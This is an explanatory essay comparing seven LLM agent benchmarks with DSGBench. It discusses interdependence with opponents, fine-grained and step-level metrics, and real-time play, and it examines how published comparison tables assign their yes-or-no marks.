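# Comparing benchmarks for LLM agents: interdependence, fine-grained metrics, decision analysis and real-time play

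## What an agent benchmark measures, and four questions to ask of it

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. For years researchers tested such models with a fixed list of questions and gave them a percentage score. Since 2023 they have also widely tested them as agents. An LLM agent is a language model that repeatedly receives an observation and chooses an action in an environment. The environment is the program that holds the state of a task or game, accepts actions and returns observations. An agent benchmark is a collection of such environments with a rule for scoring what the model does in them. The environments range from web shops and Linux terminals to poker and rock-paper-scissors.

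In an environment, a wrong action changes the model's next input and sometimes what it can still achieve, whereas a wrong answer to one exam question leaves the next question unchanged. *Evolutionary Perspectives on the Evaluation of LLM-Based AI Agents* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists five differences between chatbots and agents and treats the environment as the most fundamental.

### One episode, from first observation to score

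Suppose a benchmark simulates a small kitchen in text. The goal is "put a clean mug on the desk", and the model has ten actions to do it. The first observation describes a sink, a desk and a closed cupboard. The model replies "open cupboard". The benchmark's program checks the action against its rules, updates the state and returns a description of the open cupboard, which contains a plate and a dirty mug. The model takes the mug, puts it on the desk without washing it and declares the task finished.

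That complete run is one episode. Its trajectory is the ordered record of observations, actions and any written reasoning. A scoring rule turns the trajectory into a number. If the rule checks only whether a clean mug is on the desk at the end, this model gets 0.

Researchers usually write the loop down as a partially observable Markov decision process. In the version that Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentBoard*, use, there is a goal g, a set of states, a set of valid actions, a set of observations and a transition function T. At step t the environment is in state s_t, the model sees observation o_t and picks action a_t, and T gives the next state. "Partially observable" means that o_t can leave out part of s_t: the mug was in the cupboard before the model opened the door. The model therefore has to act on its history h_t, meaning everything it has seen and done so far. Its policy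 π gives the probability of each action, given the goal and that history. Up to small differences in notation, the probability of a whole trajectory τ is

p(τ) = p(s_0) × ∏_t π(a_t | g, h_t) × T(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t)

where the product runs over both π and T at every step. The policy π belongs to the model and T belongs to the environment, so a score always reflects both. Leave the mug on the counter instead of in the cupboard, and the same model may do better without having improved at all. Xi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *AgentGym*, complete the picture with a final reward between 0 and 1 for each trajectory. The benchmark result is then an average of such rewards over many episodes.

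An agent's score also depends, more than one might expect, on the model's prompt, its memory and the code that reads its replies. If the kitchen program accepts only "take mug", a model that writes "I'll grab the mug" fails without having made a bad decision. *AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) sorts episode endings into five kinds: normal completion, a reply in the wrong format, an invalid action, too many turns, and a history too long for the model to read. In its household tasks, 64.1% of runs ended on an invalid action and only 13.1% ended normally. Low scores on these tasks therefore reflect the 2023 models' ability to pick an action from a list more than their ability to plan household tasks.

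Prompting can change a result just as much. *GameBench* (Costarelli, Allen and colleagues, 2024) rated GPT-4 lower than a player choosing moves at random when GPT-4 answered directly, but higher when the prompt told it to reason step by step first. The reasoning prompt made the most difference in the card game *Air, Land, Sea*, where GPT-4 averaged 0 without it and 0.81 with it. A benchmark therefore scores a model together with its wrapping, including the prompt.

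### When a second player enters the kitchen

So far the model has acted alone in the kitchen. Many benchmarks add other decision-makers, and describing those benchmarks requires some game theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* entry describes the field as the study of how strategic interactions among rational players produce outcomes that none of them may have intended. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* entry defines a game as two or more players, with a set of strategies and a payoff function for each. A player is anyone who makes decisions in the game. A strategy specifies what the player will choose at every point where it may have to make a choice. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player.

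Now suppose the kitchen has a second agent with its own dirty mug, but still only one sink. Each agent must decide whether to use the sink now or wait, without seeing the other's decision. If both use it now, they block each other and neither gets a clean mug. If one uses it and the other waits, both succeed, though the one that waits loses a little time. If both wait, both lose more time. Each cell in the table below lists the model's payoff first and the other agent's second.

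| | Other agent uses the sink | Other agent waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Model uses the sink** | 0, 0 | 3, 2 |
| **Model waits** | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

An agent's best response is the strategy with the highest expected payoff given the other agents' strategies. The model's best choice therefore depends on what the other agent does. If the other agent goes to the sink, the model's best response is to wait, for a payoff of 2 instead of 0. If the other agent waits, the best response is to go, for 3 instead of 1.

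A Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, is a set of strategies, one per player, each of which is a best response to the rest, so no player gains by switching alone. In this game's two obvious equilibria, one agent goes to the sink and the other waits. In a third, both decide at random. If the other agent uses the sink with probability q, going to the sink gives the model 3(1 − q) on average, and waiting gives it 2q + (1 − q) = 1 + q. These are equal when q is one half. By symmetry, both agents tossing a fair coin is an equilibrium, and each gets 1.5 on average. Both do worse than in either of the other equilibria, where even the agent that waits gets 2.

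A game can have several equilibria, and some can be poor for everyone. Nash showed in 1950 that equilibria exist in a very broad class of games, but players will not necessarily find one. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) prove in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* that no process of adjusting play that meets a minimal set of conditions can be relied on to reach the equilibria of every game. An equilibrium is therefore much more useful as a standard for judging play than as a forecast of what two language models will do at the sink.

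The sink game is a mixed-motive game, because the players' interests partly agree (neither wants a collision) and partly conflict (each would like to go first). In a zero-sum game, such as tic-tac-toe, their interests only conflict, because whatever one player gains, the other loses. The best-known mixed-motive game is the prisoner's dilemma, which appears in two of the benchmarks below, GTBench and MAgIC. Each of two players chooses to cooperate or defect. A player gets a higher score by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both score higher if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

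Games also differ in whether they have hidden information, meaning that a player must choose without knowing something relevant, such as a rival's cards. The closed cupboard hides something too, but no opponent benefits if the agent guesses wrong. In poker an opponent does benefit, so bluffing can work. When nothing is hidden and the players move one after another, they can in principle work out the best play by backward induction (Turocy and von Stengel, *Game Theory*, 2003). They find the best final move in each position, take those moves as given, and work back to the start of the game.

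### The four questions

A score of 60% can mean quite different things on two benchmarks. Answering four questions about each benchmark explains most of the difference.

*Does the result depend on other players who respond?* *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) defines a single-agent environment as one whose next state depends on one agent's action, and a multi-agent environment as one whose next state depends on the actions of all the agents together. Adding a second agent does not guarantee interdependence, in which a player's best action depends on what other decision-makers do, and theirs on what it does. Suppose the second agent in the kitchen always waits. It is a fixed opponent, meaning that its rule for choosing actions does not change in response to the player over the course of the evaluation. The model only has to learn that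 the sink is always free, as it would learn any other fact about the kitchen. An adaptive opponent changes how it plays in response to what it has seen the player do. It might start going first after the model gives way twice, so a habit that worked in the first ten episodes can fail in the next ten.

*Is the score broken down by sub-task or ability?* The 0 for the dirty mug is an outcome score, which depends only on how the episode ends. A model that spent all ten actions looking at the closed cupboard would also get 0. A progress rate distinguishes the two models by dividing the task into four intermediate goals: open the cupboard, take the mug, wash it, and put the clean mug on the desk. The first model reached two of the four, so its progress rate is 0.5, while the second model's is 0. A score can also be broken down by ability. A capability score is meant to measure one ability, such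 as planning, and is computed from selected games or metrics. It needs an additional argument that the selected games test planning rather than, say, careful reading of long rules.

*Are single decisions judged?* A progress rate of 0.5 shows how far the model got, but not which action was the mistake. Step-level analysis assesses individual decisions within a trajectory rather than its end result. This is easy in the kitchen example. The model was right to open the cupboard and take the mug, but at the third step it should have washed the mug. "Wash mug" is the reference decision, an independently established good action with which the model's action can be compared. Any benchmark can log a trajectory, but the decisions in it still have to be assessed. This is harder with a second agent at the sink, because whether "wait" was a mistake depends on what the other agent was going to do.

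*Does the environment change while the model is deciding?* The kitchen above is turn-based, so nothing changes until the model acts, however long it takes. In a real-time environment, the state keeps changing while the model reasons, so a sink with the tap left running may overflow before the model acts. A real-time score therefore reflects both the quality of decisions and the speed of making them, and the speed depends partly on the hardware running the model.

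For a given benchmark, the answer to any one of these questions can be yes while the answers to the others are no. For example, a benchmark can report detailed progress scores without involving an opponent, and a tournament between models can produce only a ranking.

### Seven benchmarks in three families

Seven benchmarks from 2023 and 2024 differ widely in design. They fit fairly well into three families, based on what the model faces.

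AgentBench, AgentBoard and AgentGym test a model on tasks where success does not depend on an opponent, such as shopping on a simulated website, tidying a simulated house or working with a database. AgentBench is a partial exception because one of its eight environments is a card game against a scripted team, and another is a guessing puzzle in which an automatic host answers the model's questions. AgentGym is also a platform for training agents.

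Single-player or scripted games form another family. Only *SmartPlay* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2023) belongs fully to it among the seven. Its games include the Tower of Hanoi, a slot-machine problem and simplified Minecraft. It also includes rock-paper-scissors, but the opponent draws its moves from fixed, hidden probabilities.

The remaining three benchmarks are contests or social games between agents. *GTBench* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has models play classic games such as Connect-4 and Kuhn poker against conventional programs and each other. *GameBench* uses lesser-known board, card and social games, on the assumption that its models' training data included fewer strategy guides for them. *MAgIC* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) tests a model in games of deception and dilemmas about sharing, where the other players all run on GPT-4.

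| Benchmark | Authors | Year | Environments | What the model faces | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentBench | Liu and colleagues | 2023 | 8 | Tasks; a scripted team in one card game | Weighted average over the environments |
| SmartPlay | Wu and colleagues | 2023 | 6 | Puzzles and game worlds; one scripted opponent | Score per game, with a human baseline at 1 |
| MAgIC | Xu and colleagues | 2023 | 5 | GPT-4 as the other players | Win rate, plus seven capability scores |
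| AgentBoard | Ma and colleagues | 2024 | 9 | Tasks | Progress rate and success rate |
| GTBench | Duan and colleagues | 2024 | 10 | Search, random or tit-for-tat programs; other models | Relative advantage over the opponent, from −1 to 1 |
| GameBench | Costarelli and colleagues | 2024 | 9 | Other models, a random player, a human | Rating estimated from match results |
| AgentGym | Xi and colleagues | 2024 | 14 | Tasks | Final reward per episode, from 0 to 1 |

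The counts in the environments column may not be comparable, because there is no common rule for counting environments. AgentBoard reports nine tasks containing 1,013 problems, but AgentGym's comparison table lists it with 12 environments.

Two recent surveys classify benchmarks as single-agent or multi-agent in much the same way. Zhu and colleagues separate game benchmarks that test one agent on its own, such as SmartPlay, from those that compare agents, such as GameBench and GTBench. Li and colleagues list AgentBench, AgentBoard, AgentGym and SmartPlay as single-agent and GTBench and GameBench as multi-agent, and add that most existing frameworks are still limited to a single agent. In *DSGBench*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compare these benchmarks in a table of yes and no answers, several of which conflict with the surveys' classifications.

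The published scores for these benchmarks are out of date, because they mostly describe GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and their contemporaries, which are several generations behind the models of late 2026. Liu and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 completed 78% of their household tasks, for example, dates from 2023. The designs have lasted better than the scores, and the 2026 catalogue of environments by Li and colleagues still lists six of the seven benchmarks, omitting only MAgIC.

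## One published comparison and its two sets of answers

Researchers who introduce a benchmark usually include a table comparing it with earlier ones. Tang and colleagues did so in March 2025 for DSGBench, a benchmark of six strategy games. StarCraft II, in which players gather resources and build armies, and the fighting game Street Fighter III can run in real time. Civilization and the board game Stratego are turn-based. Diplomacy depends on alliances and betrayals, and Werewolf on working out who holds which secret role. The table grades DSGBench and all seven benchmarks described above, using columns that roughly match the four questions. A later revision of the paper changed both the columns and several of the answers.

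### The first version

| Benchmark | Complex game theory | Fine-grained capability metrics | Decision trajectory analysis | Real-time and turn-based | Diverse scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentBench | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| SmartPlay | no | no | no | no | no |
| GameBench | yes | no | no | no | no |
| GTBench | yes | no | no | no | no |
| MAgIC | yes | no | no | no | no |
| AgentBoard | no | no | yes | no | yes |
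| AgentGym | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| DSGBench | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The seven older benchmarks get nine yeses out of a possible 35, and none gets more than two. DSGBench gets all five and is the only one with a yes for fine-grained capability metrics.

The accompanying text explains only some of these marks. Tang and colleagues write that AgentBench and GameBench use eventual success as their core metric, which is presumably why both get a no for fine-grained metrics. They also write that GTBench, SmartPlay and MAgIC neglect the skills needed to cope with interdependence and uncertainty. This seems to conflict with the table, where GTBench and MAgIC both get a yes for complex game theory.

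### What changed in the revision

The revised table has columns for multi-agent strategic games, long-horizon planning, scenario diversity, fine-grained metrics and decision trajectory analysis. The last three carry over from the first version, two of them under slightly different names. "Multi-agent strategic games" is the nearest successor to "complex game theory". Long-horizon planning is new, and the real-time column is gone. The main changes are these:

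| Benchmark | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| GTBench, GameBench, MAgIC | Complex game theory: yes | Multi-agent strategic games: no |
| AgentBoard | Fine-grained capability metrics: no | Fine-grained metrics: yes |
| SmartPlay | Diverse scenarios: no | Scenario diversity: yes |
| AgentBench, AgentGym | Real-time and turn-based: yes | No such column |

The benchmarks had not changed. Tang and colleagues cite the same seven papers in both versions and report identical DSGBench scores for the same six models. The new marks therefore come from new criteria or reconsidered judgments.

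The first row of changes is the strangest, because the revised caption itself describes GTBench as testing competitive games, which need at least two players. Perhaps "multi-agent" means three or more players. That would rule out two-player games such as Connect-4, but it would also rule out three of DSGBench's own games, since StarCraft II, Street Fighter III and Stratego all pit one player against another. Perhaps the stress is on "strategic", meaning large games like Civilization. That would explain all three noes, but the column would then indicate a game's size and give little information about whether other players matter in it.

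AgentBoard's change of answer is easier to understand. Its progress rate shows how far a model got, which is fine-grained but does not measure a particular capability. The progress rate could count once the word "capability" was removed from the heading. However, AgentBoard also breaks results down by sub-skill, so it arguably qualified for a yes under the old heading too.

A change of wording can't explain SmartPlay's answers, because "diverse scenarios" and "scenario diversity" mean the same thing. The number of games can't explain them either, because SmartPlay and DSGBench both have six, and in the revised caption Tang and colleagues fault GTBench for having only ten tasks. One could instead count DSGBench's scenarios, of which there are 16, including six StarCraft II set-ups. But in an appendix to the revised paper, Tang and colleagues concede that the number and diversity of these scenarios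 are "somewhat restricted".

The new column on long-horizon planning has a similar problem. According to the revised caption, AgentBoard falls short because its episodes last fewer than 30 iterations (rounds of observation and action). DSGBench's games average 24 iterations in Street Fighter III, 32 in Werewolf, 60 in Diplomacy, 141 in Civilization, 450 in StarCraft II and 1,270 in Stratego. DSGBench therefore meets a 30-iteration minimum if one long game is enough, but not if every game has to reach it.

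The heading of the real-time column, "real-time and turn-based", was ambiguous. If it meant either one, GTBench should have had a yes, because Connect-4 and poker are turn-based. It presumably meant both, in which case AgentBench and AgentGym would each need at least one environment that keeps running while the model chooses its next action. The paper names no such environment. DSGBench still includes its real-time games in the revision, so dropping the column also removed a yes for DSGBench.

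### Why the marks could move

Neither version's main text defines the columns. Tang and colleagues define the five capabilities that DSGBench scores, such as real-time decision-making, which is the ability to decide effectively under time pressure. But these definitions don't explain the columns, which describe what a benchmark contains rather than what a model can do. Without a rule for assigning marks, readers can't check one they doubt, and Tang and colleagues weren't bound to their first answer.

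A single yes or no also has to cover a whole collection of environments. AgentBench has one card game among its eight environments, so whether it includes a game against opponents depends on whether one environment is enough or most of them have to qualify. An entry of "one in eight" would be better than either answer and would take up no more room in the table.

Tang and colleagues chose the columns for a table that compares their own benchmark, DSGBench, with its rivals. Its full row of yeses is not a sign of bad faith, because people often build a benchmark to fill the gaps they see in others. But other columns would have produced a different picture. Tang and colleagues estimate that running all six games, one match at a time, takes 240 hours for GPT-4o, including 90 for StarCraft II and 70 for Stratego, and 380 hours for Llama-3.1-70B. DSGBench would therefore get a no in a column headed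 "finishes within a day". It would also get a no in a column for training data, since Tang and colleagues list the lack of a shared set of recorded trajectories among its limitations. AgentGym, as a training platform, might have done better there.

The table is good evidence of what Tang and colleagues set out to build, but much weaker evidence about the other seven benchmarks.

### How AgentBoard grades its predecessors

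AgentBoard's paper has a similar table, made a year earlier, and AgentBench appears in both. The other five entries in AgentBoard's table are GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants; MINT, API-Bank and ToolEval, which test the use of software tools; and LLM-Eval, a method for grading conversations.

| Benchmark | Task diversity | Multi-round interaction | Partially observable environments | Fine-grained progress metrics | Analytical evaluation |
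|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentBench | yes | no* | yes | no | no |
| GAIA | no* | yes | yes | no | no |
| MINT | yes | yes | no* | no | no |
| API-Bank | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| ToolEval | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| LLM-Eval | yes | no | no | no | no |
| AgentBoard | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

*\* The original table has a footnote qualifying this mark.*

The overall pattern is familiar. The authors' own benchmark has a full row, and two of the columns contain no other yes. But Ma and colleagues give the reader more to work with. Their introduction explains that task diversity means covering several kinds of agent task, such as household, web and tool use, and that in a partially observable environment the agent must explore to find out what is there. (They are a little careless elsewhere: the caption refers to four guiding principles, while the text and the table have five.)

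The footnotes are the most useful part. GAIA gets a no for diversity because it consists only of question answering. MINT gets a no for partial observability because most of its tasks come from ordinary coding and mathematics tests, where the model sees the whole problem at once. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that AgentBench has multi-round tasks, but give it a no because mainly the single-round tasks separate one open model from another. This test is stricter than checking whether a benchmark contains a feature, because the feature must also affect the scores.

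The same paper also compares the benchmarks using correlations instead of yes-or-no marks. Citing earlier work by Ruan and colleagues, Ma and colleagues report that AgentBench scores correlate strongly with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, while AgentBoard scores correlate with scores on tests of reasoning and coding. These correlations depend on which models are in the sample and do not prove what either benchmark measures, but they are more informative about how the two differ than the five marks are.

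The two tables mostly agree where they overlap. Both mark AgentBench as diverse but lacking fine-grained metrics. They differ on AgentBoard. The AgentBoard paper claims that its benchmark has fine-grained metrics, while Tang and colleagues at first marked it as lacking them.

### What would justify a yes

A paper can support a "yes" by describing environments that show a benchmark has a feature, or by reporting results that show the feature affects the score. The second is harder, and Ma and colleagues required it of AgentBench's multi-round tasks.

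For interdependence, the paper should give the rules and payoffs of at least one game in which the model's best action changes when another player's strategy changes, as it does in the sink game. The paper should also state how the other players choose, so that readers can see whether those players respond to the model. The results should include the same model's play against several different opponents. If the model plays identically against all of them and still scores well, the game probably didn't test much strategic reasoning. A paper can also test directly whether a model anticipates the other players. *VS-Bench* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for models that take images as well as text, measures both how accurately a model predicts other agents' next actions and the return it earns when it plays. Together, these measures distinguish a model that predicts its opponents'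 actions wrongly from one that predicts them correctly but then chooses badly.

A broken-down score needs a published rule for each part and a separate result for each model. For partial progress, this means listing the intermediate goals and explaining how the program detects that a model has reached one. AgentBoard uses hand-labelled subgoals and compares the resulting progress rates with human ratings of 60 trajectories per task. Scoring abilities requires more. Costarelli and colleagues selected nine games so that each covers at least one reasoning skill, but this selection does not by itself produce a score for any skill. Ideally, a paper that reports a planning score would show that the score falls when planning gets harder and everything else stays the same.

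A benchmark gets a yes on single decisions only if it judges individual actions against a reference decision or another stated standard, and reports who or what applied that standard and to how many decisions. Logs are not enough, even with tools for inspecting them, which both AgentBoard and DSGBench provide. Measuring a player's position throughout a game helps, but it is not enough either. *CivBench* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) has language models play multiplayer Civilization V and estimates each player's probability of victory from the state of the game at every turn. Suppose a model's estimated probability drops from 40% to 25% in one turn. The cause could be one or more of its many actions that turn, or a rival's very good turn. Blaming a particular action would require knowing what would have happened under an alternative.

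Real-time play is the easiest of the four to document. The paper has to state that the environment keeps running while the model computes, how fast it runs, and what happens when a reply arrives late. The character may stand still, repeat its last action or carry out an order that no longer makes sense. The paper should also report response times and the hardware or service behind them. The most convincing evidence comes from playing the same game in both turn-based and real-time settings. *Beyond Scaling* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers both within one framework of one-on-one zero-sum contests. If a model wins the turn-based version but loses the real-time one, with the same rules and opponent, the difference is due to its slowness.

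## Interdependence: when another player's choice is part of the problem

Interdependence means that each player's best choice depends on the other's. In the sink game, for example, each agent should wait if the other goes. In many of the games in agent benchmarks, however, only the model has to take the other player into account.

### What interdependence is not

Randomness is different from interdependence, though it can look similar. A tap that fails one time in three makes the kitchen task uncertain, and a good agent learns to allow for it, but nothing the agent does changes how often the tap fails.

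Hidden information doesn't make a task interdependent either. In one of AgentBench's tasks, the model answers questions from Freebase, a database of over 45 million entities, which is far too large to fit into a prompt. The model acts on partial knowledge at every step, but the entries don't change in response to what it does. In chess, by contrast, both players see the whole board, but the value of almost every move depends on the opponent's reply.

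A task can have two participants without being interdependent. In AgentBench's guessing puzzles, the language model under test asks questions about a strange story, and GPT-3.5-turbo, as the host, answers "yes", "no" or "irrelevant". The host may also give a hint when the model gets stuck. But the host has no payoff, and the right answer to a question depends on the story rather than on what the host expects the model to do next.

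### Folding a fixed opponent into the environment

If an opponent's strategy is fixed, simple algebra can reduce the game to a problem with a single decision-maker, even if the opponent has its own goal.

The general framework for several players is the partially observable stochastic game. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022) defines it as a game in which every player chooses an action based on its own observation, the next state depends on all players' actions, and each player receives its own reward. With two players, if the model takes action a and the opponent takes action b in state s, the transition function T(s' | s, a, b) gives the probability of reaching state s', and the model's reward is R(s, a, b).

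Now suppose the opponent is fixed and picks b in state s with probability π_opp(b | s). Averaging over its possible actions gives

T\*(s' | s, a) = Σ_b π_opp(b | s) × T(s' | s, a, b)

R\*(s, a) = Σ_b π_opp(b | s) × R(s, a, b)

The opponent's action no longer appears on the left-hand sides, so T\* and R\* describe an ordinary environment in which only the model makes decisions. *Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) concludes that when opponents use a stationary policy, an agent can treat them as part of the world and use a standard single-agent learning method.

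If the opponent holds cards or remembers earlier moves, the state s has to include those cards and memories. The model can't observe them, so the reduced problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), as in the kitchen example with the closed cupboard.

A single-agent problem can still be very hard. Most people lose to a strong chess program, even though a program with fixed settings is formally part of the environment. *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (2022) shows that, conversely, a POMDP can be rewritten as a game against an opponent with a fixed, history-dependent policy. Each step of the POMDP becomes two steps of the game, in which the learner acts and the opponent's move then serves as the next observation. Fixed opponents can therefore be as difficult as partially observable problems in general.

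AgentBench and DSGBench both describe their tasks as POMDPs. AgentBench lists states, actions, a transition function, a reward, task instructions and observations. DSGBench lists a victory condition, states, actions, observations and a transition function that takes only the current state and the model's own action. This treats an enemy attack in StarCraft II as just another change in the environment. That is valid when the opponent is fixed, but it means the formalism can't determine whether a benchmark tests interdependence. The two benchmarks use nearly the same formalism, yet the revised DSGBench table marks AgentBench "no" and DSGBench "yes" for multi-agent strategic games.

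### Rock-paper-scissors against fixed odds

SmartPlay's rock-paper-scissors is the hard case, because the game is a textbook example of interdependence. Wu and colleagues have the model play 50 rounds against a program that throws rock, paper and scissors with fixed probabilities, and they repeat this 20 times. The model is told how many points each winning throw earns but not the probabilities, and after every round it is told what the opponent threw.

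Suppose the program throws rock with probability 0.5, paper with 0.3 and scissors with 0.2, and that a win earns 1 point, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Paper beats rock half the time and loses to scissors a fifth of the time, so always playing paper earns 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 points a round. The table shows what this and other strategies earn against the program, and against an opponent that has worked out the player's strategy and plays a best response to it.

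| Player's strategy | Average per round against the fixed program | Average per round against a best response |
|---|---|---|
| Always paper | +0.3 | −1 |
| Always rock | −0.1 | −1 |
| Always scissors | −0.2 | −1 |
| Each throw one third of the time | 0 | 0 |

Over 50 rounds against the fixed program, always playing paper earns 15 points on average. If the opponent instead plays like the fixed program for five rounds, notices the pattern and throws scissors for the remaining 45, the same strategy ends on about −43.5. The equilibrium strategy, which mixes the three throws equally, earns 0 on average against either opponent. No opponent can exploit it, but it gives up the average of 0.3 points per round that always playing paper earns against the fixed program.

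SmartPlay's program could draw all 50 throws before the first round without changing the model's task. In any benchmark, if a list of moves written in advance could replace the other player, that player isn't responding to the model.

The scoring rule fits this reading, since Wu and colleagues count how often the model picks the action that is best against the hidden probabilities. A player choosing at random would match that action in about 17 rounds out of 50. With equal payoffs, as in the illustration, choosing at random is the equilibrium strategy, so SmartPlay would give this low score to the only strategy an opponent can't exploit. In the 2023 results, human players matched the best action in 43 rounds, the two versions of GPT-4 in about 42 and 39, and the older model text-davinci-003 in 17. Wu and colleagues observed that the commercial models explored at first and then exploited the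 opponent's bias. This is the right approach here, but it would be risky against an opponent doing the same to them.

SmartPlay's two-armed bandit has almost the same structure as rock-paper-scissors, which is in effect a bandit with three arms. The model chooses between two slot machines with hidden payout probabilities, again for 50 rounds and 20 runs, and the score again counts choices of the better option. Rock-paper-scissors is easier in one respect, because the opponent's throw shows what all three actions would have earned, while a slot machine shows only the result of the arm the player pulled.

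Even so, text-davinci-003 chose the better machine in almost 47 rounds but did no better than chance at rock-paper-scissors. A likely reason for the gap is that rock-paper-scissors has more rules to apply. The model has to work out from the opponent's throws which throw does best against them, and account for the points for each kind of win. Strategic skill can't explain the gap, since neither the machines nor the opposing program reacts to anything. Wu and colleagues say their games test nine abilities, none of which involves anticipating another player.

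### Opponents that change

Between the fixed program and the adaptive opponent lie several cases that a yes or no would blur.

A model may know that its opponent's policy is fixed but not which policy it is. *Single-Agent Planning in a Multi-Agent System* (2025) solves one single-agent problem for each policy the opponent might have, then chooses the action with the best average value, weighted by how likely each policy is. Suppose the rock-paper-scissors opponent is either the rock-heavy program above or a paper-heavy one, which throws paper with probability 0.5, scissors with 0.3 and rock with 0.2. If both are equally likely, paper earns 0.1 on average and scissors 0.05, so the model should start with paper. If the opponent then throws paper, the probability that it is the paper-heavy program rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.3) = 62.5%, and scissors becomes the better choice, earning about 0.11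 on average against 0.05 for paper. The model learns about its opponent much as it would learn about a slot machine. The method relies on the opponent not evolving, and it needs more computation as the number of players grows. Three possible policies for each of four opponents already make 81 combinations to solve.

An opponent can also change without responding to the player. In *Anticipating Oblivious Opponents in Stochastic Games* (2024), the opponent switches between several policies with fixed probabilities. Recent rounds matter more than old ones because the opponent may have switched since. The current policy is one more hidden part of the state, so the game is still a POMDP, though solving it with general methods takes a lot of computation.

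An adaptive opponent could be a program that counts the model's throws and always plays whatever beats the most common one. A model that understands this rule can win every round. If it has mostly thrown paper, the program will play scissors, so the model can win with rock until rock becomes its most common throw. The program then switches to paper, and the model should switch to scissors.

This example also exposes a weakness in the distinction, because whether an opponent is "fixed" depends partly on how many rounds one treats as a single problem. If one takes all the rounds together and includes the counts in the state, the counting program also follows a fixed rule, and the problem again reduces to a single-agent one. But nobody can write down such a rule for a human, or for a rival that is also trying to predict the model's choices. *Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning*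 gives familiar examples from strategy games, where players disguise their strategy early on, play defensively when ahead and take more risks when behind.

### Aquawar, AgentBench's card game

According to the revised caption in the DSGBench paper, AgentBench doesn't consider multi-agent scenarios. That claim is too strong, because AgentBench's card game, Aquawar, has two players.

Each player has four fish, each starting with 400 health points. On each turn, a player chooses one of their living fish to either make a normal attack on one enemy or use its special ability. A normal attack initially does 100 points of damage. The player with more surviving fish at the end wins. Liu and colleagues test two versions of the game and average the results. In the second version, a player also guesses the identity of one enemy fish each round, and a correct guess does 50 points of damage to every living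 enemy fish.

The guessing makes concealment valuable. The sample prompt lists the enemy team's fish as a spray, a flame, an eel and a sunfish, but doesn't identify which is which. Only the spray and the eel can hit all their enemies at once. The eel and the sunfish pass most of the damage they take on to their teammates, but the spray doesn't. An enemy fish that does both of these things must therefore be the eel.

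The attack on all enemies takes 70 points from each fish on a full team, or 280 in total, but it narrows the attacker's identity to two candidates, and a correct guess can then take up to 200 points from the attacker's own team. A careful opponent would consider this risk and might sometimes hold back. AgentBench's scripted opponents don't take it into account. One acts at random. The other attacks all enemies whenever it can, checks whether it can eliminate a fish with one hit, and otherwise prefers special abilities to normal attacks. This second script reacts to the state of the battle, so a list of moves written in advance couldn't replace it. But its rule stays the same however the model plays, so the model can learn to interpret its moves without having to allow for bluffs.

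Liu and colleagues use 20 test games. Their main text gives the win rate as the metric, but the detailed description uses 0.7 times the win rate plus 0.3 times the damage rate (damage inflicted as a share of total health). In 2023, GPT-4 scored 74.5 out of 100, Claude 2 scored 55.5 and GPT-3.5-turbo scored 33.7. Like many AgentBench scores, these partly reflect how well a model follows instructions. Across all models, 38.5% of runs ended because the model replied in the wrong format. With only 20 games, a few lucky wins can also shift a score noticeably.

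The rules of Aquawar would support a much stronger test of interdependence if two models played each other.

### DSGBench's own opponents

All six of DSGBench's games involve other players, but how well they test interdependence depends on who those players are. Tang and colleagues had each model play 10 matches per scenario against either the game's built-in computer players or GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model.

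A built-in AI is the same kind of opponent as Aquawar's script, although it may play far better. The StarCraft II scenario settings include the opponent's strategy and difficulty level, so a researcher can raise the difficulty while keeping everything else the same. This is hard to do when the opponent is a language model.

GPT-4o-mini is a more responsive opponent. In a Stratego match that Tang and colleagues reproduce, both sides give written reasons for their moves, and the opponent's reasons include where the other player's strong pieces might be. A language model given the record of a match can detect a habit and change its plan before the match ends, and Stratego matches are long enough for that. But the model's weights don't change between matches, so unless the prompt includes a record of earlier matches, GPT-4o-mini plays ten matches as ten separate games.

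The results also depend on this opponent. A model that exploits a weakness in how GPT-4o-mini plays Stratego may beat it ten times out of ten and still lose to an opponent without that weakness.

### A graded scale

A five-level scale describes these differences better than a yes or no:

- **No other player.** Only the model's actions and chance affect the result.
- **Fixed opponent.** The opponent may react to the state of the game, but always by the same rule.
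- **Another model in a single game.** The opponent can interpret the model's moves and respond within the game, but it carries nothing over to the next.
- **Repeated play with memory.** The same players meet again and remember what happened, so habits, reputations and retaliation begin to matter.
- **Play with communication.** The players also exchange messages, which can be promises, threats or lies.

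| Benchmark | Other players | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| AgentBoard | None | No other player |
| AgentGym | None | No other player |
| SmartPlay | A program with fixed odds, in one game of six | No other player, except for one fixed opponent |
| AgentBench | A scripted team, in one environment of eight | No other player, except for one fixed opponent |
| GTBench | Conventional programs and other models | Fixed opponent to repeated play; one negotiation game adds an exchange of offers |
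| GameBench | A random player, other models, a human | Fixed opponent to single games; communication in its social games |
| MAgIC | GPT-4 in every other role | Communication in its games of deception |
| DSGBench | Built-in AIs or GPT-4o-mini | Fixed opponent to single games; communication in Diplomacy and Werewolf |

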